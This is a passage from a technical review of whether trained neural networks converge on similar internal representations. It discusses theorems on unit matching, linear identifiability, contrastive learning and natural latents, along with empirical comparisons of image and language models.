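In the first network, the unit with sum p outputs 0 until p reaches 0, and then its output starts to rise. At that point, the sums in the next layer start changing at a different rate. In the second network, one unit's sum rises from 0 to √2 while the other's falls from √2 to 0. Neither sum drops below zero, so neither ReLU switches on or off, and the sums in the next layer change at a constant rate throughout.

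If the networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer, the second network must have a kink exactly where the first one does. Otherwise, a linear map would have to turn the first network's bent path into the second network's straight one. It could do this only by discarding the direction in which the path bends, and weak alignment does not allow maps that discard information. The kink occurs where a unit's sum is zero, and two linear functions that are zero in all the same places are multiples of each other. The second network therefore has a unit that is a rescaled copy of the first network's.

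This explains why individual units can be meaningful in ReLU networks, although nothing in Braun and colleagues' linear networks favours one set of axes over another.

The theorem does not extend to distances between inputs. Yamins and Nayebi point out that two networks can have the same units but different numbers of copies of each, which can make their RSA scores arbitrarily low. CKA has the same weakness. They propose removing the redundant part of the geometry before comparing networks. They also compare solutions to the same task, while Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic hypothesis, expect some agreement even between networks with different tasks.

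### What the bound means for oversized networks

Suppose a task requires a network to use 80 units in some layer. If the layer has 100 units, at least 80 percent of them have exact partners in the other network. If it has 8,000, the guaranteed share is 1 percent.

The 1 percent is a minimum, and it could describe different situations. The other 7,920 units might be unused. Then we could delete them, or absorb them into the linear part of the layer, and the remaining 80 would match perfectly, so the two networks would differ only in irrelevant ways. If the surplus units are used, the theorem applies to them as well, and they all have partners, provided that the two networks are weakly aligned at both layers. But if training gave each network its own surplus of used units, weak alignment would fail at one layer or the other and the theorem would not apply.

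So it matters a great deal whether we can expect weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi address this with a "zippering" theorem, in which alignment at the last layer spreads backwards through the network. They assume only that the two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, which is automatic if their outputs are identical. The last layer's sums are built from the previous layer's ReLU outputs, so any kink in those sums comes from a unit in the previous layer. Both networks' outputs have kinks in the same places, so matching the kinks also matches the units that produced them. The second-to-last layers are therefore strongly aligned, and the same argument then applies to each earlier layer in turn.

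The argument is harder for deep units because earlier layers have already bent the input space many times, which breaks each unit's kink into many separate pieces. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes that all the pieces made by one unit match pieces made by a single unit in the other network. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU with no kinks, Yamins and Nayebi use complex analysis instead. In both cases they show that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being an exception.

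Zippering also requires the networks to be minimal, which roughly means that every unit must produce a kink that no other unit in its layer shares. The two networks can start with different widths, because one can first delete unused and duplicate units. But if one network has extra units with distinct kinks, the theorem does not imply that those units match any in the other network.

For minimal networks, this result means that H(I|B,T), in the notation of the previous section, would be zero if we described the internals by their units and ignored order and scale. Knowing exactly what such a network did would then tell us everything about its units. Two minimal networks with identical outputs match whether the task is hard or easy, so difficulty matters only indirectly. A hard task makes a layer of a given width use more of its units, which brings the network closer to minimal.

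The guaranteed match therefore depends on the ratio of m(ε) to d, which greater capability could raise or lower. Suppose that developers double the layer from 100 units to 200, and the bigger network reaches a lower loss that requires 96 used units instead of 80. The task has become harder by the theory's measure, but the guaranteed match has dropped from 80 percent to 48 percent. If they had kept the layer at 100 units and reached the same loss through better training, the guaranteed match would have risen to 96 percent.

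### When the match is only approximate

Two real networks never have exactly the same outputs, and no linear map fits one layer to another perfectly. Yamins and Nayebi therefore prove approximate versions of both theorems. The approximate weak–strong bound is

$$\text{AxisAlign}^{\theta}\;\ge\;\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}-\frac{\left(\lVert W\rVert\,\omega_1+\omega_2\right)^2}{\kappa^2 d}$$

θ, a number below 1, is how closely two units must agree to count as a match, and ω₁ and ω₂ are the errors of the linear maps at the two layers. ‖W‖ measures the size of the second network's weights between the layers. The last term is the number of needed units that may fail to match, divided by d. If the errors are large enough to allow 20 failures, the guarantee for the layer of 100 units drops from 80 percent to 60 percent. Halving both errors would reduce the possible failures to 5 and raise the guarantee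 to 75 percent.

The difficulty is κ, which depends on the family of networks and on θ. The proof shows that κ is greater than zero, but not how much greater. If κ is tiny, the right-hand side is negative for any realistic error and the bound is useless. Yamins and Nayebi leave calculating such constants to future work.

For zippering, there is a similar bound on the fraction of units that match in an earlier layer r:

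$$\text{AxisAlign}_r^{\theta}\;\ge\;1-\frac{e^2\,L_r^2L_{r+1}^2\cdots L_{s-1}^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r}$$

where e is the mismatch at the last layer, s, and each L is a limit on how much the mismatch can grow in one step backwards. To see how this behaves, take layers of 100 ReLU units, θ = 0.9, a mismatch of 0.1 and an L of 2 at every step. These values are invented, and the theorem also requires e to be small enough for each step to be valid. One layer back, at least 96 percent of units match. Two layers back the figure is 84 percent, and three layers back it is 36 percent. At four layers the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller L would carry the alignment further, but in a network with dozens of layers, even a modest growth in error at each step could exhaust the guarantee well before the first layer.

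### Are real networks close to minimal?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They acknowledge that nobody knows how close real networks come to being minimal, but they think many are closer than their size suggests. Layer width is a better comparison for m(ε) than the total number of weights, because a network can have far more weights than it needs to fit its data and still use most of the units in each layer. Layers are also not enormous compared with what they have to do. A standard vision transformer, for instance, has 3,072 hidden units in each feedforward layer, and it needs them to describe almost any photograph.

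They also point out that language models keep improving as developers increase their size, data and computing power together. This suggests that the models use the added capacity, which is a fair reply to the assumption that most of a big network is unused. But it shows only that m(ε) keeps rising, and the bound depends on whether m(ε) rises as fast as the width. If a network used only half of its new units, the ratio of m(ε) to width could still fall.

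One experiment that Yamins and Nayebi cite counts somewhat against an exact match. Researchers trained several copies of a network similar to AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different seeds. The copies were close to linearly aligned before each layer's nonlinearity, much less aligned after it, and closely aligned again before the next one. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop as a sign that the units are used. However, if every unit in one copy were a positively rescaled version of a unit in another, as exact zippering implies for ReLU networks, the copies would be as closely aligned after the nonlinearity as before it. The drop therefore suggests that these networks share much of their linear content but not all of their units.

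Yamins and Nayebi find that in transformers, the weak–strong argument applies to the hidden units and attention heads inside each block, but not to the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its output. Two transformers' residual streams can be linearly aligned without sharing any individual coordinates, so failing to find matching coordinates there would not count against the theory.

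Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating m(ε) directly, either by removing units from a trained network until its performance drops or by retraining it with narrower layers. Even if the ratio turned out to be high, training could in principle favour the exceptions to zippering. These exceptions have measure zero, but training does not choose weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect training to favour them, and they leave the question open.

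## What equal outputs prove about internals

Yamins and Nayebi's zippering theorem applies only to minimal networks. A result on identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internals, holds for one large family of models without requiring minimality or a particular architecture, but it covers only the last hidden layer.

### Identical probabilities

Most classifiers and language models end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), its representation in the last hidden layer. It also stores a vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as a label or a word. The score of an output is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

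$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models have M-dimensional representations and give every output the same probability on every input, then an invertible linear map converts one model's representations into the other's. Their proof builds on earlier work about recovering the hidden sources of a signal.

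The proof compares two outputs, a and b. When we divide their probabilities, the sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Each pair of outputs gives one linear measurement of f(x), and M measurements in independent directions determine f(x), a vector with M coordinates. The same measurements determine the other model's vector. The g vectors do not depend on x, so a single matrix A converts one representation into the other for every input.

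The proof requires the differences between g vectors to span all M dimensions (the "diversity condition"), which takes at least M + 1 different outputs. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, meets the condition easily. Its smallest version has a 768-dimensional representation and chooses among about 50,000 words and word fragments.

A linear map can still change which inputs are neighbours. In this invented example, model 2 is model 1 with the first coordinate of every representation doubled and the second halved. The first coordinate of every g vector is halved and the second doubled.

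| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(first input) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| f(second input) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| f(third input) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.75) |
| g(red) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| g(green) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| g(blue) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

For the third input, both models give scores of 0 for red, 0 for green and 1.5 for blue, or probabilities of about 15, 15 and 69 percent. They also agree on the other two inputs. But the first input's nearest neighbour is the second input in model 1, at a distance of 1, and the third input in model 2, at a distance of 0.75.

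Identical outputs therefore guarantee that a linear stitching layer could translate between the two networks' last layers, but inputs can still have different neighbours and distances in each. In the earlier notation, H(I|B,T) is zero if we describe the last layer only up to a linear map, but it can be large if we describe the layer by which inputs are neighbours.

Trained models never have exactly the same outputs, so Roeder and colleagues also measured how similar their representations were. They used canonical correlation, which finds the linear maps that make two representations correlate as strongly as possible. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, the correlation between runs rose with the amount of data and with network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 hidden units. They then ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. The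 last layers were much more strongly correlated across sizes than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but doesn't quite test it, because the theorem compares models of the same width and the four GPT-2 models have representations of different widths.

### Nearly identical probabilities

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For two models, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability for each output to the second's, averaged using the first model's probabilities as weights. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like and still have representations that are far from being linear maps of each other.

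Two models can have a small KL divergence even when they disagree greatly about the relative probabilities of unlikely labels, because the divergence weights each label by its probability. Suppose two image classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 0.999 for some picture. One gives "automobile" 0.00099 and "ship" 0.00001, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0045. But the ratio of automobile to ship is 99 in one model and 1/99 in the other, and Roeder and colleagues' proof recovers the representation from the logarithms of such ratios.

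Nielsen and colleagues' construction uses this gap. In a two-dimensional example, one model represents the inputs as one cluster per label, arranged around a circle. Each cluster lies in roughly the same direction as its label's g vector, and all the g vectors have the same length. A second model has the same clusters in a different order around the circle, and each g vector has moved with its cluster. Both models choose the same label for every input, but for some reorderings no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

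Lengthening all the g vectors makes both models more confident, so the probabilities of the other labels, on which the models disagree, shrink towards zero, but the representations do not change. When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

If each input has only one correct label, both models can also have a training loss arbitrarily close to zero. On such tasks, equal performance can become weaker evidence of similar representations as models improve, because a confident model's outputs contain little usable information about the labels it rejects. This conflicts with the convergence reading, although it concerns what is possible rather than what training usually produces.

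Nielsen and colleagues propose another distance that does imply similarity. For each output, one takes the two models' log-probabilities, divides each by a measure of how much it varies across inputs, and subtracts one from the other. The spread of this difference across inputs is one component. Other components make the same comparison across outputs and check that the scales agree, and the distance is the largest component. An unlikely label counts as much as a likely one. If the distance is at most ε, then

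$$\text{dissimilarity of representations}\;\le\;2M\varepsilon$$

where the dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1 and makes allowance for the linear maps that leave the outputs unchanged. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That is 0.25 for a two-dimensional representation but about 0.00065 for one with 768 dimensions. The image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained had only two dimensions and were still too far apart for the bound to apply.

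Those classifiers sorted the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a canonical correlation of only 0.55, so training can produce reordered clusters. However, the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical, and two dimensions leave unusually few ways for ten categories to be neighbours.

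In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points on a plane. They kept those that were more than 90 percent accurate. The wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance, and their representations were more alike. The experiment doesn't separate width from performance, since the networks they kept could still differ in accuracy.

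### Similarity learned from co-occurrence

The outputs of these models don't determine the distances within f or g, because the inverse stretch in g can cancel any stretch in f. This cancellation isn't possible in a learner that uses the same function on both sides of the dot product. Huh and colleagues base their mathematical argument for the Platonic hypothesis on learners of this second kind.

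A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those that someone paired at random. Let P(a,b) be the probability that a genuine pair consists of a and b, let P(a) and P(b) be their overall frequencies, and let q be the share of genuine pairs in training. By Bayes's rule, the odds that a given pair is genuine are

$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}$$

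In the version of the loss that is easiest to analyse, the best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of these odds. If the learner's score is f(a)·f(b), then at the optimum

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}+c$$

where c is log(q/(1 − q)). The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. It measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. For example, suppose white dogs and snow each make up 10 percent of observations, and "white dog, then snow" makes up 4 percent of genuine pairs. Chance would give 1 percent, so their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39.

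The squared distance between two representations is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), so the constant c cancels. The statistics of the data therefore fix every distance, and the representations of two such learners can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

This result applies to two networks that see the same observations. To extend it to one network that sees photographs and another that reads text, Huh and colleagues assume a world of separate events, each with exactly one photograph and one description that no other event shares. Two descriptions then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding photographs, so the pointwise mutual information is the same in both media, and so are the distances.

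This step fails if different events get the same description. Suppose black dogs are as common as white ones but rarely appear with snow, so that black dogs with snow make up 0.5 percent of genuine pairs, compared with 4 percent for white dogs with snow. The pointwise mutual information between black dogs and snow is then log 0.5, or about −0.69. If every description just says "dog", the text gives only one value for dogs and snow, log(0.045/0.02), or about 0.81. By this measure, white dogs are nearer to snow than black dogs in the photographs, but the difference is lost in the text. Huh and colleagues accept that their argument is strictly valid only for one-to-one observations, and suggest that otherwise the shared information would limit how far two models can agree.

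A second condition is that vectors with the required dot products exist, and for some tables of numbers they don't. Huh and colleagues prove that they exist if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that events often recur near themselves and no pairing of different events stands out too much. They call this smoothness requirement somewhat strict but expect that it could be relaxed.

The objective matters as well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compare two contrastive learners in a simplified world of this kind. At the optimum, the dot products of one learner follow the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio, while those of the other follow the ratio itself. After normalization, if D is a squared distance in the first, the squared distance in the second is

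$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where t is a setting called the temperature. With t = ½, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is unchanged, so the two learners have the same nearest neighbours. Their proportions change, so CKA stays below 1 however much data the learners get.

In Shi and colleagues' simulations, learners needed a great deal of data even to agree on the order of distances between inputs. With 2²⁸ examples (about 270 million), none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed on the full ranking of distances among eight test inputs. With 2³⁴ examples (about 17 billion), 94 pairs did. The theory had predicted a threshold close to this.

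### How training chooses among equivalent solutions

Even when many internals give identical outputs, training might always arrive at the same ones. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that it does in one idealized setting. Their networks are linear, with trainable layers between fixed invertible ones, and the correct outputs include random noise independent of the input. Linearity makes the mathematics solvable, and Simon and colleagues list linear networks among the settings that give intuition about how real networks learn.

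As in Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the best solutions have many different geometries, but training is more likely to reach some than others. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual learning rule, takes steps of finite size based on a few random examples at a time. Earlier research found that this is approximately equivalent to minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly individual examples would change the weights. Because the target outputs are noisy, individual examples would still change the weights even at the best solutions, so the penalty favours the solutions where this effect is weakest.

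Suppose network A receives an object's length and width in metres, while network B receives the length in metres and the width in centimetres. Both have one hidden layer and must output both quantities in metres, and length and width vary independently and by the same amount. Under Ziyin and Chuang's equations, the penalty for both networks is smallest when the hidden layer represents length and width on the same scale, so the first layer removes the difference in units. Their theorem extends this to networks of different widths and depths that receive any invertible linear transformations of the same data. Every hidden layer of one network then matches every hidden layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale.

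Ziyin and Chuang argue that none of the three causes proposed by Huh and colleagues explains this result. The result involves only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so they do not differ in capacity or in how simple that function is. A preference for small gradients resembles a simplicity bias, but it applies to the internals instead of the overall function.

They also identify six ways to break the match:

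- weight decay
- infinitely small training steps
- different linear transformations of the correct outputs
- training that stops short of a best solution
- inputs with features that only one network sees
- a matching solution so sharply curved that training with finite steps cannot settle there.

In the example with metres and centimetres, weight decay would give the two networks different hidden layers. Network B has to divide the width by 100, and weight decay favours dividing by 10 in each layer. Network B's hidden layer would then represent width on a scale ten times larger than length, while network A's would represent both on the same scale.

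Shi and colleagues study weight decay in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With infinitely small training steps and no weight decay, a quantity that depends on the difference between the two layers' weights never changes during training. Two runs from different random starting weights therefore end with different geometries, however much data they have. Adding weight decay leaves only one possible geometry. This result is compatible with the previous one, although it seems to contradict it, because both runs receive inputs in the same form. Weight decay removes the influence of the starting weights, but the geometry still depends on the units of measurement.

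The simulations mostly matched the theorem. Without weight decay, no pair of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any sample size. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Starting from very small weights had the same effect.

Nonlinear image classifiers only partly followed the linear theory. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both neighbours and distances, within tolerances that Shi and colleagues had fixed in advance. All 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay, although the researchers had predicted that this would not happen reliably. Neighbourhoods in these networks were therefore more stable than the linear theory suggests. Small starting weights helped less than the researchers had expected.

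### Translating hidden variables

These results all concern vectors and the maps between them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider a more abstract case, in which two people, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

Suppose two observers both see two well-separated regions of a gas in a sealed container. Each observer needs a hidden variable that accounts for everything the regions have in common, so that once its value is known, one region gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Temperature meets it, at least approximately, and also meets a second condition, redundancy, because either region alone is enough to work out the temperature. A variable that meets both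 conditions is a natural latent.

If Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's variable must determine it, because both regions contain the information in her variable and his accounts for everything the regions share. His variable may also contain other information, so hers need not determine his unless his is natural too.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other variables give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of the first region as his hidden variable, since that would leave nothing about the region to explain. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of this state and, by the same argument, of the second region's state, which is the redundancy condition.

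The theorem allows for approximation. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two majorities nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

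But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two observables, so it does not solve the problem that Nielsen and colleagues raise. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. Even when a translation preserves information, it may be nonlinear and change which points are close together. Wentworth and Lorell expect, but have not proved, that systems with limited room for intermediate results will represent natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that account for the dependence between the observables.

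Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, asks whether transducers that behave almost alike have almost the same structure once they contain nothing unnecessary. A transducer is a model with hidden states that receives an action, produces an output and moves to another state. One that alternates between outputting 0 and 1, for example, needs only two states but could be built with four.

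Ordinary transducers can behave similarly but differ in structure, even for some simple behaviours. For linear transducers, whose states are vectors, the structural mismatch is at most proportional to the difference in behaviour, provided that the behaviours are close enough and a finite number of dimensions can describe the target behaviour. A similar result holds, under further conditions, for transducers in which the last state, action and output determine the next state. Earlier experiments had found signs of this kind of structure inside trained networks, but the guarantee applies only to minimal models.

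### Which assumptions real networks meet

Language models usually meet the diversity condition, but many image classifiers do not. A standard ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has a 2,048-dimensional representation before its output layer. The 1,000 probabilities sum to one, so they depend on at most 999 dimensions of that representation, and at least 1,049 have no effect on them. Two networks can therefore produce equal outputs while differing in those unused dimensions, although training may still make them similar.

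Nearly equal probabilities may be stronger evidence of similar internals in language models than in classifiers with one correct label per input, because many words can continue a sentence and a good model has to get the probabilities of several of them right. But Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few words are plausible, and the rest of the vocabulary has little effect on the training loss.

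Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. A more recent theorem by Yamins and Nayebi partly solves it, but only for minimal networks.

The derivation doesn't need the one-to-one assumption when two contrastive learners see the same kind of data, but the assumption is clearly false for photographs and captions. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that no image conveys easily. Most language models also aren't the kind of contrastive learner used in the derivation. They have separate f and g functions, so a change in one can still be offset by a change in the other.

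Developers commonly train networks with weight decay. This rules out Ziyin and Chuang's perfect match when networks receive differently transformed inputs, but it favours agreement between runs on the same inputs. Two language models of the same width, trained on the same text with the same vocabulary, therefore come closest to meeting the assumptions. If their probabilities were exactly equal, the theorem would guarantee a linear map between their last layers, but researchers would still have to measure whether those layers also share neighbours.

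## Surveys of models trained on the same kind of data

Researchers can look for convergence by running the same inputs through many trained models and checking whether the better models are more alike internally. This is simplest when all the models take images or all take text. But the models were not built as an experiment, so the better ones usually also differ from the worse ones in size, data and design.

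### Image networks grouped by the tasks they solve

Early studies compared networks by width rather than capability. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio reported in 2018 that wider image networks had more similar internal representations, and Kornblith and colleagues found the same in 2019 using the similarity measure CKA.

Huh and colleagues measured capability more directly. For each of 19 tasks, they trained a linear classifier on top of each of their 78 image networks, then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved. Within each group, they computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores for all pairs of networks on 1,000 photographs of places and averaged them. Groups that solved more tasks had higher averages. On a map that placed similar networks close together, the strongest networks formed a tight cluster, with the weaker ones scattered around it.

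The grouping may have produced part of this pattern. Two networks that each solve 17 of the 19 tasks must share at least 15, but two that each solve three may share none. Networks in the strong groups therefore have similar abilities, which may not be true in the weak groups. If we matched pairs by which tasks they solve, the difference between strong and weak groups might shrink.

The 49 ResNet-18s could have provided a tighter test, because they share an architecture and training objective and differ mainly in their training images, but Huh and colleagues pooled them with the other models. Even among the ResNet-18s, those trained on realistic photographs would probably be more capable and also have more similar training images.

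The result also depends on the similarity score used, since the trend was very weak with CKA. When Gröger and colleagues later corrected such scores for chance in comparisons of image and text models, trends in CKA largely disappeared but trends in shared neighbours remained.

### Transformers and state-space models

Most language models are transformers, so it is hard to tell what comes from the text they were trained on and what comes from their shared design. State-space models such as Mamba have a different design. They compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism can access every earlier word.

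In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared two transformers, Pythia and Falcon, with two state-space models of matching sizes, Mamba and FalconMamba. They recorded about 500,000 representations of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A single direction accounted for much of the variation between representations in the transformers, while the variation was spread much more evenly in the state-space models. Results from Jamba2, a hybrid model, suggest that attention causes the difference, because the leading direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed.

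The two designs agreed much better in narrower comparisons. Across 10,000 tokens, a token's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped heavily with its ten nearest neighbours at the same relative depth in the other. CKA was low on general text, even after the researchers equalized the variation in all directions, but high on sentences that all expressed one kind of fact, such as people's occupations.

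Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, so shared data explains their shared neighbourhoods more easily than copied design does. Pythia's agreement with the finished Mamba reached its final level after about 5,000 steps, or 4 percent of Pythia's training, and changed little afterwards. This agreement may be easy to reach, since a token's nearest neighbours could often be the same word in similar sentences.

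Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models on whole sentences from the web. The models seem to agree strongly on the distances between sentences overall, but only weakly on the distances between close neighbours. Over all pairs of sentences, two models' distances had a rank correlation of about 0.53. Among pairs that were close neighbours in at least one of the two models, the correlation was only about 0.10.

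The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz asked which tokens are neighbours, while Wu and Khosla asked whether two models put the distances between neighbours in the same order. In the earlier example of five pictures on a line, swapping the dog and the horse left the cat with the same neighbours but reversed their order. Correlations also tend to be lower when all the distances are small and similar, so some of the drop may be statistical.

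Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by changing the sentences given to one model in each pair. Scrambling the words roughly halved the correlation, from 0.47 to 0.22, while paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.44. Adding or removing a negation also had a large effect, but replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president" made almost no difference. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show whether two models represent who did what to whom in the same way. The study pools models of very different ages and sizes, and does not test whether the better ones agree more.

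### Problems that models solve and problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined whether language models that represent a question similarly also answer it similarly. They gave 14 models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and computed CKA for every pair of models. The rows below do not all use the same layers, so figures are comparable only within a row.

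| What differs | CKA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of processing | Before the decision: 0.875 | After the decision: 0.274 |
| Difficulty, all subjects | 0–4 models correct: 0.897 | 10–14 models correct: 0.830 |
| Difficulty, mathematics only | Hard: 0.76 | Easy: 0.89 |
| The pair's answers | Different: 0.951 | Same: 0.906 |
| The pair's success | Both wrong: 0.959 | Both right: 0.897 |
| Training | Untrained: 0.864 | Trained: 0.612 |

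The "decision" is the first layer whose activations let a simple classifier predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode questions alike but reason differently. That could explain the drop to 0.274, but so could the families' different vocabularies, because a model's late layers also prepare its next token. Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers were the most similar across four sizes of GPT-2, which share a vocabulary. They also used a score that, unlike CKA, ignores stretching.

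The comparison by difficulty is surprising on the convergence reading, since one might expect models to be most alike on the problems they handle well. The mix of subjects could explain part of the overall gap, because any competent model will separate an arithmetic problem from a question about common sense. But the gap also appeared within science and within common misconceptions. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over hard problems, which reduces the differences between them. They attribute the reversal in mathematics to the small number of correct ways to do arithmetic. This explanation resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing.

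The paired models' internals were slightly less alike on problems where the models gave the same answer, so the similarity in this study does not simply reflect agreement in outputs.

The untrained networks, which had random weights and no capability, were more alike than the trained ones, and a nearest-neighbour score gave the same ordering. Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a common starting point. Alternatively, the similarity may reflect the wording of the problems, since an untrained transformer can still pass on which tokens a prompt contains. In either case, a high score is evidence of convergence only if it exceeds what the architecture and the inputs would produce without training.

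These comparisons sort problems rather than models, so they don't show what happens as models become more capable. Adding two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters changed the averages by less than 0.01, to 0.901 for hard problems and 0.839 for easy ones.

### An explanation from shared attributes

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a reason why strong models would share neighbours but not distances. They assume that every object has a few attributes from a long list, and that a model represents the object approximately by adding up one direction per attribute:

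$$f(x)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{attributes of }x} m_i(x)\,a_i+\eta(x)$$

Here aᵢ is the model's direction for attribute i, mᵢ(x) is the weight it gives that attribute, and η(x) is an error due to limited training data. The attributes belong to the object, so they are the same for every model, but the directions, weights and errors can differ.

If the directions are nearly at right angles and the errors are small, the dot product of two representations depends almost entirely on the attributes that the objects share. Suppose two models represent only two attributes, being an animal and having fur. Dogs and wolves have both, sharks have only the first, and cars have neither. A model that gives both attributes a weight of 1 has dot products of 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and shark, and 0 for dog and car. A model that gives fur a weight of 2 and animal a weight of 1 has dot products of 5, 1 and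 0. The dog's neighbours come in the same order in both models, but the dot products are in different proportions, which lowers CKA.

Bangachev and colleagues prove a general version of this. When the errors and the overlap between directions are both small enough, the number of shared attributes nearly determines which objects are close together. Very uneven weights could still change the order of objects that share similar numbers of attributes.

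On this account, stronger models have more similar neighbourhoods because they were trained on more or cleaner data, which reduces the errors. If so, models should agree more about common words than about rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues found this when they compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for uses such as search. Agreement fell for rarer words roughly as expected from sampling error, and it was higher when both models had been trained on more data.

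The evidence fits the proposed role of error quite well, but it doesn't establish whether the shared attributes come from facts about the world or from regularities in the models' shared training text. For common words in particular, any two models are likely to have been trained on many of the same sentences.

### Repeated runs of one language model

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Runs of the same size differ only in their seed and share the same data, objective and architecture.

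On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement had peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models were just starting to give non-random answers. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract parts of speech, names, sentiment and other properties from each run's representations, and these worked about equally well for every seed. The runs therefore contain similar amounts of information, but the study did not compare their geometries directly.

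In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five of the ten runs at each size. The predictions first became more alike as the runs learned how common each word is. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they became sharply less alike as each run began to use the surrounding text in its own way. Every run improved throughout this period, so greater capability does not always make even outputs more alike.

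After step 2,000 the runs slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare words ended further apart than before training.

This is good evidence that larger models with the same architecture and training data produce more similar outputs, at least up to 410 million parameters. In the earlier notation, H(B|T) falls with size. We cannot infer that H(I|B,T) also falls, because the researchers did not compare the runs' internals.

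### Shared data, copied designs and borrowed outputs

Released models could resemble each other even if greater capability did not make them more alike. Their developers use much of the same training text, copy successful architectures, and sometimes train one model on another's outputs (distillation).

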